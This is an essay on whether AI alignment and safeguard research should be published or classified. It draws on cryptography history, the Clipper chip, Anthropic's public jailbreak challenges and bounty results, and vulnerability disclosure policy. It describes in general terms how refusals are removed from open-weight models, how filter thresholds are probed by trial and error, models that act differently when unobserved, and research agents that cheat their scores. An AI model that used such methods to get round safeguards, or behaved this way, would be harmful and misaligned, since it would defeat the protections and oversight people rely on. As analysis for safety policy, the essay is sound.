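People who wish AI had developed more slowly have some reason to regret that training with human feedback was public. But when the first paper on the method appeared in 2017, its results concerned video games, and no official could easily have shown a clear connection to national security. If an official had classified it anyway for the default ten years, it would have stayed secret until 2027. American companies and the safety researchers who have been looking for the method's faults would also have had to do without it or reinvent it.

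### A model that does what its owner wants

Training a model on human feedback makes it follow the preferences of whoever gives the feedback. Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned GPT-3 with a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with human values in general. A ministry of propaganda could follow the same procedure after hiring 40 people with different preferences.

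Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, turn this worry into a general argument about AGI:

- An AGI with goals of its own might try to seize power, since power helps with almost any goal.
- An AGI that does what its controllers want won't do that on its own account, but it will help them seize power if they ask.
- Better alignment therefore lowers the first risk and may raise the second.

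They don't think the two risks must always trade off. In principle, developers could align a system with everyone's interests, leaving no outsiders for it to harm. But in practice the developers, or anyone who steals the model, can use the same techniques to give it new goals. The Anthropic researchers who invented constitutional AI, a training method in which another model gives most of the feedback, admitted that it makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

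How easily an alignment method can be misused also depends heavily on the kind of alignment it produces. Suppose a hospital has one system that shares its present goal of treating patients well, and another that does whatever management currently wants. If a corrupt manager takes over, the first system may resist, while the second will help him defraud patients. Safety researchers often want systems that people can correct, because a system's first version will probably contain mistakes, but this also makes it possible for the wrong person to change the system for harmful purposes.

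Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter "necessarily speculative", and their argument is about systems that don't exist yet. They recommend good governance, methods for controlling AI that might be misaligned, and work on robustness, but not secrecy. Robustness keeps a system's behaviour stable when someone gives it strange or hostile inputs. They think it is less likely to help people misuse AI because it doesn't give the system new goals.

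If one accepts the argument, it still matters who would misuse the system. Classifying an alignment paper wouldn't stop an ordinary user with bad intentions, who doesn't need to read it because the company has already applied the method to the product. The method is useful to people who can retrain a model, which means other developers, governments with their own AI programmes, and people who have stolen a model's weights. Those governments already have the basic version from 2022 and several improvements on it. Secrecy could only deny them a new method, which would only matter if the old ones left their models too unreliable to use.

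If AI systems become much more capable, a dictator might want them to replace his human enforcers but hold back until they obey reliably. An alignment method could then remove that obstacle. This seems to be the best case for classifying an alignment method, but it applies much more strongly to methods that make models obey than to methods that detect lies or make a model refuse to help with crimes.

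### Removing a safeguard

Some interpretability research is dual-use, since people have used its findings to weaken refusals in open-weight models. How much it would have helped to keep those findings secret depends on who has the model.

Companies that offer a model only over the internet generally don't let customers see or change its internals, so a finding about those internals is of little direct use to a criminal who is only a customer. The danger is mostly with open-weight and stolen models. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a small amount of further training can also undo a model's safety training. Anyone who can apply the interpretability finding can probably do that too, so hiding the finding would take away one of their methods and leave them the other.

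Delaying publication is useful if someone can act in the meantime. A developer that hasn't yet released its next open-weight model could strengthen it or decide to keep it closed, but nobody can repair the copies of an older model that people have already downloaded. Telling developers first and the public some months later would give most of this benefit, whereas a classified finding might never reach a developer whose staff have no security clearances.

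Robustness research is an example of how much the four claims can differ. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider it one of the safer kinds of research, because a more robust model is harder to misuse. Delaney and colleagues consider some of it safer to leave unpublished, because an attacker who reads about a defence can learn how to defeat it. Both can be right, since the first judgement is about using the research and the second is about publishing it. Delaney and colleagues think publishing interpretability research is relatively unproblematic.

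A rule that treated all dual-use alignment work alike would cover a lot of research. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They classified 31 as work on making better use of human feedback and 19 as mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out step by step what the parts of a model do. Together, these two groups make up more than 60% of the papers. The count excludes research the companies did not publish, and Delaney and colleagues expect some of that work to have commercial value.

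### Whether interpretability helps everyone build better models

The fourth claim has caused the longest argument among safety researchers. The argument became heated over H3, an alternative to the usual design for language models. Researchers at Anthropic had found that language models contain "induction heads", parts that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it before will follow it again. H3's designers cited this finding as a motivation. People who had supported interpretability for safety reasons worried that it was helping to build more capable models.

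Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, partly because they worried that such research could make AI models more capable. They knew of no case in which making a network easier to understand had directly done so. But they expected this to change, because a tool that helps researchers understand a model well enough to catch it lying might also help them improve it. They suggested publishing routine findings and detection tools widely, and showing work with more potential to improve models to a few trusted people first. They thought a small number of papers would account for most of the good and most of the harm, so a researcher who had published five minor papers without trouble shouldn't conclude that a major one was safe.

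Hobbhahn and Chan also give a reason for secrecy unrelated to capability. Developers may train their models to pass any published test for deception, as they could with published hacking tasks. This supports withholding a few tests, but not the science behind them.

The comments under the post contain most of the arguments on both sides. One commenter thought that understanding and improving networks were "all one tech tree". If someone understood a Go-playing network well enough to write out its method by hand and no longer need the network, that understanding would also help enormously with building better systems. The commenter thought that alignment needs about that much understanding, and that interpretability had been harmless so far because it wasn't yet any good.

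This commenter was replying to someone who saw no evidence that interpretability was especially useful for capability work, and who thought the field was so small that publishing helped its researchers far more than it helped the many people working on capability. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 people work on interpretability and 30,000 on making models more capable. A paper that saves each of the 300 a month frees up 25 years of work in total, or about 8% of what they do in a year. If it also saves a week for one in a hundred of the 30,000, that group gains nearly six years of work, or about 0.02% of its yearly total. The paper would have to save all 30,000 people a month each to speed up both groups equally.

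Very few papers do that, but a new basic design for language models might, and nobody can reliably predict which interpretability finding will lead to one. In the discussion *Interpretability externalities case study*, a participant who had been part of the original argument thought the H3 paper shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction. The discussion also includes the view that building extra structure into networks almost always works less well than simply using more computing power. Attention, the mechanism by which a model decides which earlier words matter for the next one, is an obvious exception.

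Attention is also where interpretability may have helped capability most. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, claims that long study of attention has led to many fundamental improvements in models. It counts informal tinkering and intuition as interpretability, which makes the field look more productive than a narrower definition would. The essay also calls for methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement, so some supporters of interpretability hope for the same effect that worried Hobbhahn and Chan.

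Classifying this research poses a further problem because the companies that do much of it also build the most capable models. Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post disagreed about how much pressure Anthropic's interpretability team felt to produce commercially useful results. Even without such pressure, a classified finding would still be available to colleagues training the company's next model, but not to a university group that wanted to use it to check that model.

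Another commenter stressed that interpretability produces tools as well as ideas, and that tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and repair them, as happened with cars and programming libraries. This commenter would accept AI capabilities arriving six months sooner if it meant everyone could look inside their own models fairly easily. People who think those six months could determine whether anyone solves alignment in time would refuse that trade.

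### How far safety scores follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the standard arguments for and against several branches of safety research. They found both sides equally convincing, so they decided to rely on measurements instead.

The researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score, based on 12 ordinary tests of skills including mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. To calculate it, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores along which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. They then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on various safety tests, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A result of 100% means the more capable model always gets the better safety score, and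 −100% means it always gets the worse one.

| What the safety test rewards | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Resisting tricks that people have written to get past refusals | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
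| Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams meant to measure the same thing. About half of the safety tests they examined mostly measured general capability. They call it "safetywashing" when someone presents an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety.

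The study by Ren and colleagues measures whether more capable models get better safety scores. The first claim about dual-use is the reverse, that a safety method makes a model more capable, so the study doesn't directly answer the question about secrecy. A method could also raise a model's score on MT-Bench without improving its mathematics. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the study left out interpretability because it had no well-established tests.

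Even so, the results should make both sides more careful. If a new method only raises a model's score on a test like MT-Bench, it may have made the model more capable in general. A rival would then want it, and publishing it would do less for the rival's safety than advocates of openness hope. A method that improves resistance to jailbreaks probably does something that extra computing power alone doesn't, so it is harder to call it a capability secret. Ren and colleagues want the correlation with capability reported for every new safety test, and that number would also help officials decide whether to classify a paper.

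### Researchers who chose secrecy themselves

Some safety researchers have kept their work secret without any order from the state. The best-known case is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work. MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) explained that the institute had recently decided to keep new results internal unless someone made a case for releasing them.

MIRI was working on "deconfusion", which roughly means getting clear enough about ideas such as goals and agency to think coherently about advanced AI. It wanted to keep this work private partly because it worried that a clearer understanding of how intelligence works would help people build powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it. It also wanted its researchers to follow an idea wherever it led, without asking at every step whether it would be safe to publish. Secrecy usually gets in the way of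 thinking, but it may help researchers think more freely if they are afraid of what readers might do with their work.

MIRI's nondisclosure policy did not cover all of its research. The *November 2018 newsletter* (2018), which announced the policy to subscribers, also listed several new public posts on decision theory and on AI systems that accept correction, and launched the yearly fundraiser. The following spring, MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) told supporters that research had "continued apace", a claim they could not check for the undisclosed work.

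MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, later concluded that their alignment research had failed. Secrecy may not have been the reason, since the problem was very hard and plenty of open research programmes have failed too. But outsiders can't learn much from the failure because they don't know which ideas MIRI tried or why those ideas didn't work, so another group could spend years repeating the same work.

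Other people have taken the idea further than MIRI did. Some writers on LessWrong use the word "exfohazard" for information that does harm by spreading, even if it doesn't harm the person who first has it. In the strictest view, nearly every insight about AI is an exfohazard. The reasoning is that far more people, with far more money, are trying to build powerful AI than to align it, and that alignment is harder and needs more sequential steps. A finding that helps both groups equally therefore brings the dangerous system closer without making it likely that anyone will be ready for it. On this view, researchers should share their insights with a few trusted colleagues or nobody.

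This is a serious argument, and it explains why a publication can do harm even though its author only wants to help. It has some practical weaknesses, though:

- Most ideas for improving AI don't work, and companies ignore nearly all of them until somebody has good experimental evidence. An outsider who fears that a blog post will speed up the leading companies is probably overrating the post.
- People who don't discuss their ideas with experts have trouble finding out whether the ideas are new. They may keep something secret that the companies have known for years.
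- There are few safe ways for independent researchers to share secrets. In practice, "trusted colleagues" tends to mean friends, and a talented student in another country isn't one of them.

A milder form of secrecy avoids some of these problems. Suppose a researcher has an idea that would be important if true, and that anyone building AGI would have to discover. The researcher can keep the idea secret while working out what it means for safety, then publish once someone else has made it public. Little is lost by waiting if the safety work is only useful for systems that rely on the idea, but the researcher has to be right about that and has to work without help.

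MIRI and the others were free to abandon secrecy at any time, so the case for voluntary secrecy doesn't by itself justify classification.

### What outside critics find

The usual reply to the exfohazard view is that nobody is likely to solve alignment alone. People publish partial solutions, others find their faults, and the next attempt is better. A group that keeps its partial solutions to itself is betting that it can finish the job without outside criticism.

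*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour in a model. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their results weren't comparable because the researchers had used inconsistent methods. If the first two papers had come from separate classified projects, the third team might never have seen them, leaving each project to rely on its own partly correct conclusion.

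Lan and colleagues also argue that people who work on medical AI and autonomous systems make little use of interpretability findings because they can't certify that the findings are valid. They want the field to develop guidelines through continuous shared reviewing. Secrecy would make this harder for hospitals that might one day rely on an interpretability tool to check a diagnostic model. The example also shows that openness alone isn't enough, since both conflicting papers were public and a third team still had to sort out the disagreement.

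Some researchers worry that people will mistake a published partial solution for a complete one. For example, a method might make a model behave well when people are watching but do nothing to stop it from behaving differently when they aren't. A company that doesn't believe models behave differently when unobserved might adopt the method, declare its model safe and release it. Withholding the method could then prevent a disaster, even though the method doesn't make models more capable.

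Withholding a partial safety method only helps if the company would have waited without it. Someone who expects the leading developers to go ahead anyway, as Kokotajlo does, will prefer that they at least have the partial method. Researchers who publish the method can also say what it doesn't fix. A careless company may ignore the warning, but regulators, customers and the company's own staff could use it to argue for delay.

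### Questions to ask about a new paper

A reader who wants to judge a new alignment or interpretability paper could ask one question for each of the four claims:

1. Does the method raise a model's scores on general tests, compared with the same model without it and for the same cost?
2. Who could do harm with it that they can't do now, and would they need to retrain a model or only use one?
3. Does it show how to remove a safeguard from a model that people already have?
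4. Whose work does it speed up most, as a share of what they already do?

If any answer is worrying, the case for secrecy also depends on whether it would keep the method from those people for long enough, and on who else would lose access to the method.

Publishing Anthropic's work on induction heads seems clearly right. The work describes something existing models already do, so it doesn't raise any model's scores by itself. It also gives a dictator no new control over a model and removes no safeguard. The fourth question is harder, because the designers of H3 did get an idea from the work. But it gave interpretability researchers one of their clearest examples of what a part of a model does, which was worth a lot to such a small field. Secrecy probably wouldn't have lasted either, since a rival could have found induction heads by studying its own language models.

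Software that does alignment research by itself is a harder case. Suppose a company builds a group of AI agents that design alignment experiments, run them and write up the results. Its paper contains the agents' findings, an account of how they went wrong, and the software that organises their work. The company should treat these differently:

- **The findings** need the same four questions as any other alignment paper. That a machine produced them makes little difference, except that readers have more reason to check them.
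- **The mistakes** should be public. If the agents cheated by finding a way to raise their score without solving the problem, every other group that uses such agents needs to know.
- **The software** does badly on the first and fourth questions. Somebody could tell the same agents to make models more capable, and the companies with the most computing power could run the most agents. Holding it back makes sense, at least until competitors have something similar.

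The company would probably keep the software to itself anyway, for commercial reasons. If the government could and did classify it, the main effect might be to stop the company from showing it to an uncleared academic who wanted to check whether the agents' findings were real.

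## Whether AI safeguards are stronger when hidden or when openly tested

A company that hides how its safeguard works slows down attackers, but also the people who might find the weaknesses before attackers do. Cryptographers, and later programmers, have argued since the nineteenth century about which effect is larger. Their answers only partly apply to AI, because a model's safeguard differs from a cipher in important ways.

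### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a short secret that its users choose and can replace. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system".

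An army that uses the same cipher machine in a thousand places has to expect the enemy to capture one. If only the key needs to be secret, the army can change its keys that day and carry on, but if the design also needs to be secret, it has to replace every machine.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a designer may keep the design secret, as the NSA usually does with its ciphers, so long as the system would remain secure if the secret got out. This is milder than the slogan people often turn it into, "no security through obscurity", which means that nobody should rely on an attacker's ignorance of how a protection works.

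### When disclosure helps

Soldiers learn a different slogan, that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, told a mailing list of security researchers about a model he had built to explain how both slogans could be right. It depends mainly on three questions:

- How often can an attacker try?
- How much does the attacker learn from each try?
- Can defenders use what is disclosed?

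A troopship's sailing date is worth hiding because the enemy gets one chance to sink the ship, and the public can't use the date to protect it. There is less reason to hide a popular program's code, because attackers can try millions of times on their own copies and learn from each failure, while other programmers can use the published code to find and fix mistakes.

*Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) pointed out that Swire rated his factors as high or low and put no numbers on them. It also highlighted his example of surveillance, where secrecy helps a great deal. Someone whose phone is tapped learns almost nothing from being overheard, so they have no reason to change their behaviour.

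In 2002 the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson proved that under ideal conditions it makes no difference whether a system is open or closed. His paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, starts from a standard model of software testing. If testers fix every flaw they find, the chance of finding another in the next hour is roughly K/t, where t is the number of hours of testing so far and K depends on how good the code was to begin with. If K is 1, testers who have spent 10,000 hours will need about another 10,000 to find the next flaw.

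Now suppose the company hides the code, and this makes every flaw five times harder to find:

1. The defenders' 10,000 hours remove only as many flaws as 2,000 hours would have removed with the code open.
2. An attacker who could read the code would therefore find a flaw in about 2,000 hours.
3. The attacker can't read it either, so the search takes five times as long, which is 10,000 hours again.

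In general, if hiding the code makes flaws λ times harder to find, the attacker's hourly chance of finding one is (1/λ) × K/(t/λ), which is still K/t. Research that Anderson cites puts λ between 3 and 5 for mature software. The second step also implies that someone who steals the design needs only 2,000 hours, a fifth of the time an attacker would have needed if the company had published the code from the start.

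The result assumes that there are enough flaws for statistics to work, that the flaws are independent and alike, that people find them at random, and that somebody fixes each one immediately. Anderson's purpose was to direct attention to the cases where these assumptions fail. Several of them matter for AI:

- **Slow repairs.** One study found that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them. While a repair is pending, publication helps attackers more.
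- **Related flaws.** Banks used obscure processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.
- **Motivation.** Evaluators whom the vendor pays are often much worse at finding flaws than competitors, or students who want to be famous.
- **Many rare flaws.** Suppose a system has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one of them, which takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who has already spent a million hours has probably not found that one.

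The last case resembles a language model, since there are far more possible ways to phrase a request than anyone could test.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let investigators with legal authority decrypt them. Like many AI safeguards, this wiretap feature had to work even if the product's own user tried to defeat it. At the start of each call, the chip sent a block of data containing that call's key, encrypted so that only the government could read it. The chip at the other end would not decrypt anything until it received a valid block. The government classified the chip's cipher, Skipjack, as Secret.

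Critics asked why anyone should trust a cipher they couldn't see, so the government gave five outside experts access to it. One of them worked for AT&T, which was building a chip containing the cipher into a telephone device. According to *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993), the five met for three days in June and three in July, and ran tests in between. They didn't have time to match the scale of the NSA's own evaluation, so they mainly reviewed how the agency had designed and tested the cipher. They found no significant risk that anyone would break it through a shortcut or, in the next 30 to 40 years, by trying every key.

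Brickell and colleagues also concluded that Skipjack's strength did not depend on secrecy, so the cipher met Kerckhoffs's requirement. The government kept it secret because publication would have revealed the NSA's design techniques and let people build devices that used the cipher without a working wiretap feature. The five experts left the rest of the system, including that feature, for a later report.

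Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, found a flaw in the wiretap feature. By his account in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the NSA invited him to its headquarters, let him take home sample cards containing a related chip, and agreed that he could publish his results. He fed a card altered blocks and watched which ones it accepted. The validity check was only 16 bits long, so it had 65,536 possible values. After about that many tries, he could produce a block that passed the check but contained nothing investigators could use. He could then use the strong cipher without the wiretap, which the secrecy about Skipjack was supposed to prevent, and he had done it without knowing how Skipjack worked.

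The government's reply, NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, makes some fair points. The flaw didn't expose anyone's conversations. Blaze's draft gave a delay of 28 minutes, far too long for setting up a phone call, and a criminal could more easily buy a different device. The statement adds that government researchers had known a determined user could defeat the feature and had accepted this. If so, secrecy had hidden a known weakness from the public while the government was asking them to adopt the chip. A news story archived by the Cypherpunks mailing list reports that Dorothy Denning, one of the five reviewers, said the flaw did not undermine Clipper, but that "it's good to know what the vulnerabilities are".

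Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without him, because it needed expensive hardware when encryption was becoming almost free, and because a database of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves.

The reviewers' judgement of Skipjack held up fairly well after the government declassified the cipher on 24 June 1998. A day later, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) reported in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* that in a few hours they had found an attack on a version with 16 of the cipher's 32 rounds. They suspected that Skipjack lacked a large margin of safety, but their attack did not break the full cipher.

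The cleared experts were probably right about the part they had studied, but Blaze, an outsider who knew less, found the weakness in a different part. He needed a working card and permission to publish, but not the classified design. Clipper is therefore better evidence for letting outsiders attack a system than for publishing how it works.

### What would count as the key

A cipher's key is random, private to its users and easy to replace. No part of a learned safeguard, such as a filter, has all of these properties. The closest equivalent is probably the filter's weights, which a company can keep secret. But the same filter usually protects many customers, so an attack that works for one person works for others too. The weights are also harder to replace than a key, because the company has to train a new filter, which may share some of the old one's weaknesses if it is trained on much the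 same data.

A threshold, meaning how suspicious a conversation has to look before the filter blocks it, is much easier to change, but an attacker can estimate it by trial and error.

Attackers also learn more from a failed attempt to get past an AI safeguard than from a wrong guess at a cipher key. A wrong guess at one of Skipjack's 80-bit keys ruled out only that key. A person whose request an AI model blocks can compare it with a similar request that got through, and adjust the next one. With unlimited tries, an attacker could learn a lot about which requests a filter blocks without seeing its design.

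When a model runs on a company's own servers, the company can see attempts to bypass its safeguards and can close the account, and the attacker may not know when an attempt has succeeded. A novice who gets a recipe for a chemical weapon, for example, can't easily tell whether it is correct. This uncertainty limits hackers much less, because they can run the code and see what happens.

A hosted model's biggest advantage is in repairs, because the company can update its filter for every customer at once, whereas a software maker has to wait for customers to install a patch. No copies are left unpatched, which largely removes the danger Jim Reavis described, that a patch helps attackers break into systems that haven't installed it. Anderson cites the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who thought this danger might even outweigh the benefit of fixing flaws.

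Stricter filters usually block more harmless requests, and a fix to a safeguard may stop only the attack that prompted it. After Amazon researchers found a way past Claude Fable 5's safeguards in 2026, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks more than 99% of attempts to use that method, according to a summary on the security news site ThreatCluster. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks methods the researchers didn't try.

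Open-weight models change all of these answers. No part of the safeguard can serve as a secret key, because the attacker has the weights and can run the model without any filter. The attacker can also make unlimited attempts unobserved, and a new version doesn't fix the copies people already have. Hiding a safeguard's design therefore achieves very little once a developer has released the weights, and hostile testing before release becomes more valuable.

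### Anthropic's challenges

The best public evidence on openly tested safeguards concerns Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic trains them on artificial conversations, which a model generates from a written list of allowed subjects, such as recipes for mustard, and forbidden ones, such as recipes for mustard gas.

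The company mainly wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. A narrower jailbreak might reveal one fact, but a novice trying to make a weapon would need reliable help with many steps.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a first test in which Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Of those invited, 183 actively took part (Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). The company estimates that they spent at least 3,000 hours on it over two months, and nobody got detailed answers to all ten test questions with one method.

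Anthropic investigated one report that had looked like a success and found that an error in the surrounding software had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the filter had flagged it. As with Clipper, the testers found a fault outside the part that the designers had worked hardest on.

The prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Anthropic made a more usable version and, for a week in February 2025, invited the public to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats with the model. The filters held for five days. Over the next two, four participants got the model to answer all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another method to be borderline universal, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

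The invited experts tested a stricter prototype with different questions, so the results don't show that an open crowd is better at finding weaknesses. The public challenge was also easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. And Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weaknesses they found.

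*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of four later rounds. It calls an attack a high-risk vulnerability if the attack gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Ordinary traffic refused |
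|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, better filter for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal state | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The improvement is probably real, though weaker than it looks from the totals. If the final version were no better than the earlier design, testers would still have found at most one vulnerability in it about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems together, which had 8 vulnerabilities in nearly a million attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier design. A difference that large in the newer systems' favour would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The rounds also differed in their questions, prizes and underlying models, so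 any comparison is rough.

Honest users also benefited, because the final version refuses only about one request in 2,000 and adds a small fraction of the computation that the earlier design did. Anthropic might have found these improvements without outside testers, but it could hardly have trusted a filter that uses less computation without someone trying to break it.

No participant in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but expert attackers outside the bounty did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. If Anthropic had relied on the bounty alone, it would have overestimated the system's strength. This supports Anderson's point that who does the testing can matter as much as how many hours they spend.

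All these figures come from the company that makes the product and chose the questions. The company also published its failures, which makes the successes easier to believe. Later claims are harder to check. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic said when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026 that more than 1,000 hours of outside bounty testing had produced no universal jailbreak. A researcher later claimed publicly to have broken the safeguards. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, already public information, SecurityWeek reported. Outsiders had no independent tester's report to compare with either account.

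### Independent tests and protection for the testers

Government testers can provide that comparison. UK AISI and CAISI both attacked versions of the constitutional classifiers for Anthropic, as did the research group FAR.AI. UK AISI has also published findings about safeguards across companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 states that its experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, but that the time they needed rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. A hospital can use that information to choose a model, while attackers learn mainly that persistence works, which most of them already know.

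Published AI defences that looked strong have repeatedly failed when researchers who knew the design attacked them. Companies can't hire everyone capable of such attacks, and those who work without an invitation may be breaking a company's terms of use. The company could close their accounts or sue them.

Security researchers have faced this problem before. In February 2003 Citibank obtained a court order to stop Anderson and two colleagues from reporting weaknesses in cash-machine systems, which they had disclosed as expert witnesses at a trial. They had expected the order and published the attacks a few days before the hearing, and people downloaded their report more than 110,000 times. The bank would probably have attracted less attention if it had not gone to court.

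Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). It has three main parts:

- Researchers would report flaws in a standard format and follow agreed rules about how they test.
- Developers would run disclosure programmes open to outsiders, and promise not to punish anyone who keeps to the rules.
- A shared centre would pass reports to every developer and organisation affected, because a method that works on one company's model often works on another's.

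The last part would especially help small developers. A company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model may never hear about a jailbreak that a researcher reported to the model's maker.

Anthropic has adopted some of this for its own models. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for universal jailbreaks and aims to give people one legitimate place to report methods that are already circulating. An earlier bounty, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, covered unreleased filters so that the company could fix them before customers depended on them. In 2026 Anthropic also invited reports of hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5 and published a draft scale of jailbreak severity. Developers and governments had no agreed way to describe severity, and a shared scale might have been useful in June, when Anthropic and the Commerce Department disagreed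 about whether one jailbreak justified cutting off Fable 5.

A reporting channel still needs a deadline after which the flaw can be published. Anderson recalls giving one vendor time to repair a flaw before he published it, and the vendor spent the whole period arguing internally about which department was to blame. He reports that opinion was moving towards disclosure after a fixed notice period, because companies often do very little without the threat of publication. The period could be short for a hosted model, but it is harder to choose for an open-weight model.

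### What obscurity is good for

Secrecy can still add protection to a safeguard that works without it. Sharma and colleagues published their lists of allowed and forbidden subjects and explained how they trained the filters, but they left out certain details "to preserve system security". An attacker who has to discover those details spends time and money, and leaves traces that the company may notice. The PIN processors went about 20 years without a known attack, and differential cryptanalysis went unpublished for about 16.

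Some parts of an AI safeguard suit secrecy better than others. Banks don't usually announce the payment amount that triggers a fraud check, and an AI company has similar reasons to hide its filter's threshold. If it published the number, an attacker with a similar filter could adjust a request until it scored just below the threshold. The NNSA's list of warning signs for nuclear conversations also suits secrecy, and Anthropic could publish how well the resulting filter worked without revealing the list.

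Live monitoring rules are even better candidates for secrecy. If a company quietly flags an account for review without blocking anything, the attacker sees no sign of having been detected. The company can also change a leaked rule overnight, so a monitoring rule is closer to Kerckhoffs's key than the filter's weights are.

Keeping thresholds secret hurts honest users, though. A security engineer at a water company who asks how a known attack works may be refused without explanation, and can't tell whether to rephrase the question, apply for special access or use another model. The AI developer could explain the rule in general terms and offer an appeal without publishing the threshold.

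### What classification would add

A company that hides its threshold can still invite hundreds of strangers to attack its product. But if a government classified the work on a safeguard, every tester would need a clearance. The review of Skipjack, a classified cipher, had five experts and lasted a few weeks, whereas Anthropic's public challenge had 339 participants in one week.

Anderson's model gives a rough idea of what is lost by excluding outside testers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that outsiders would spend 10,000 hours attacking a safeguard whose design they can't see, while cleared experts who can see the design work five times as fast but have only 500 hours. The experts would remove as many weaknesses as the outsiders would in 2,500 hours. Under ideal conditions, an ordinary attacker would then find the next weakness in about 2,500 hours instead of 10,000. The experts would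 have to work 20 times as fast as the outsiders to match them. A brilliant cleared team might do better than in this example, but governments rarely have many such people to spare.

How much a government loses also depends on what it classifies. If only the design is secret and the product is on sale, outsiders can still attack it, as Blaze did. Classifying the weaknesses does more damage. A student who hopes to build a reputation by breaking a famous model has no reason to work on a result that nobody may read, and a rival developer whose filter has the same weakness gets no warning. Briefly delaying publication would protect customers while the company repairs its filter, without causing either problem.

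Secrecy is easier to justify for a model that runs only on a classified network. Few attackers can reach it, so they get few tries and learn little from them, and uncleared defenders have no direct use for the details of its safeguards. The agency that runs it would still need testers who are motivated to break it, preferably from outside the team that built it. If it uses the same filter as a commercial model, attacks on the commercial model also test the agency's safeguard, and the agency would benefit from reading what the attackers publish.

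## What defenders lose when an agency withholds a software flaw

Governments also keep weaknesses in ordinary software secret, sometimes for years, so that their spies can use them. One of these weaknesses leaked in 2017, and an attack that used it disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Auditors counted the cancelled appointments, which makes the case unusually good evidence of how secrecy can harm civilians, although it has a serious complication.

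The National Security Agency breaks into foreign computers and helps defend American ones. If one of its researchers finds a flaw in Windows that Microsoft doesn't know about, the agency can use it to read a foreign ministry's email, or it can tell Microsoft. It can't do both for long, because Microsoft's patch would go to the ministry as well as to a hospital in Ohio. While the agency stays silent, the hospital is exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw or steals it from the agency.

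Keeping the flaw secret can also protect the hospital. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, wanted the government to keep some flaws for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). Some of those actors attack hospitals. But the agency's staff know exactly what they would lose by disclosing a flaw, while the harm it might do to a hospital is hypothetical until an attack happens.

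### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

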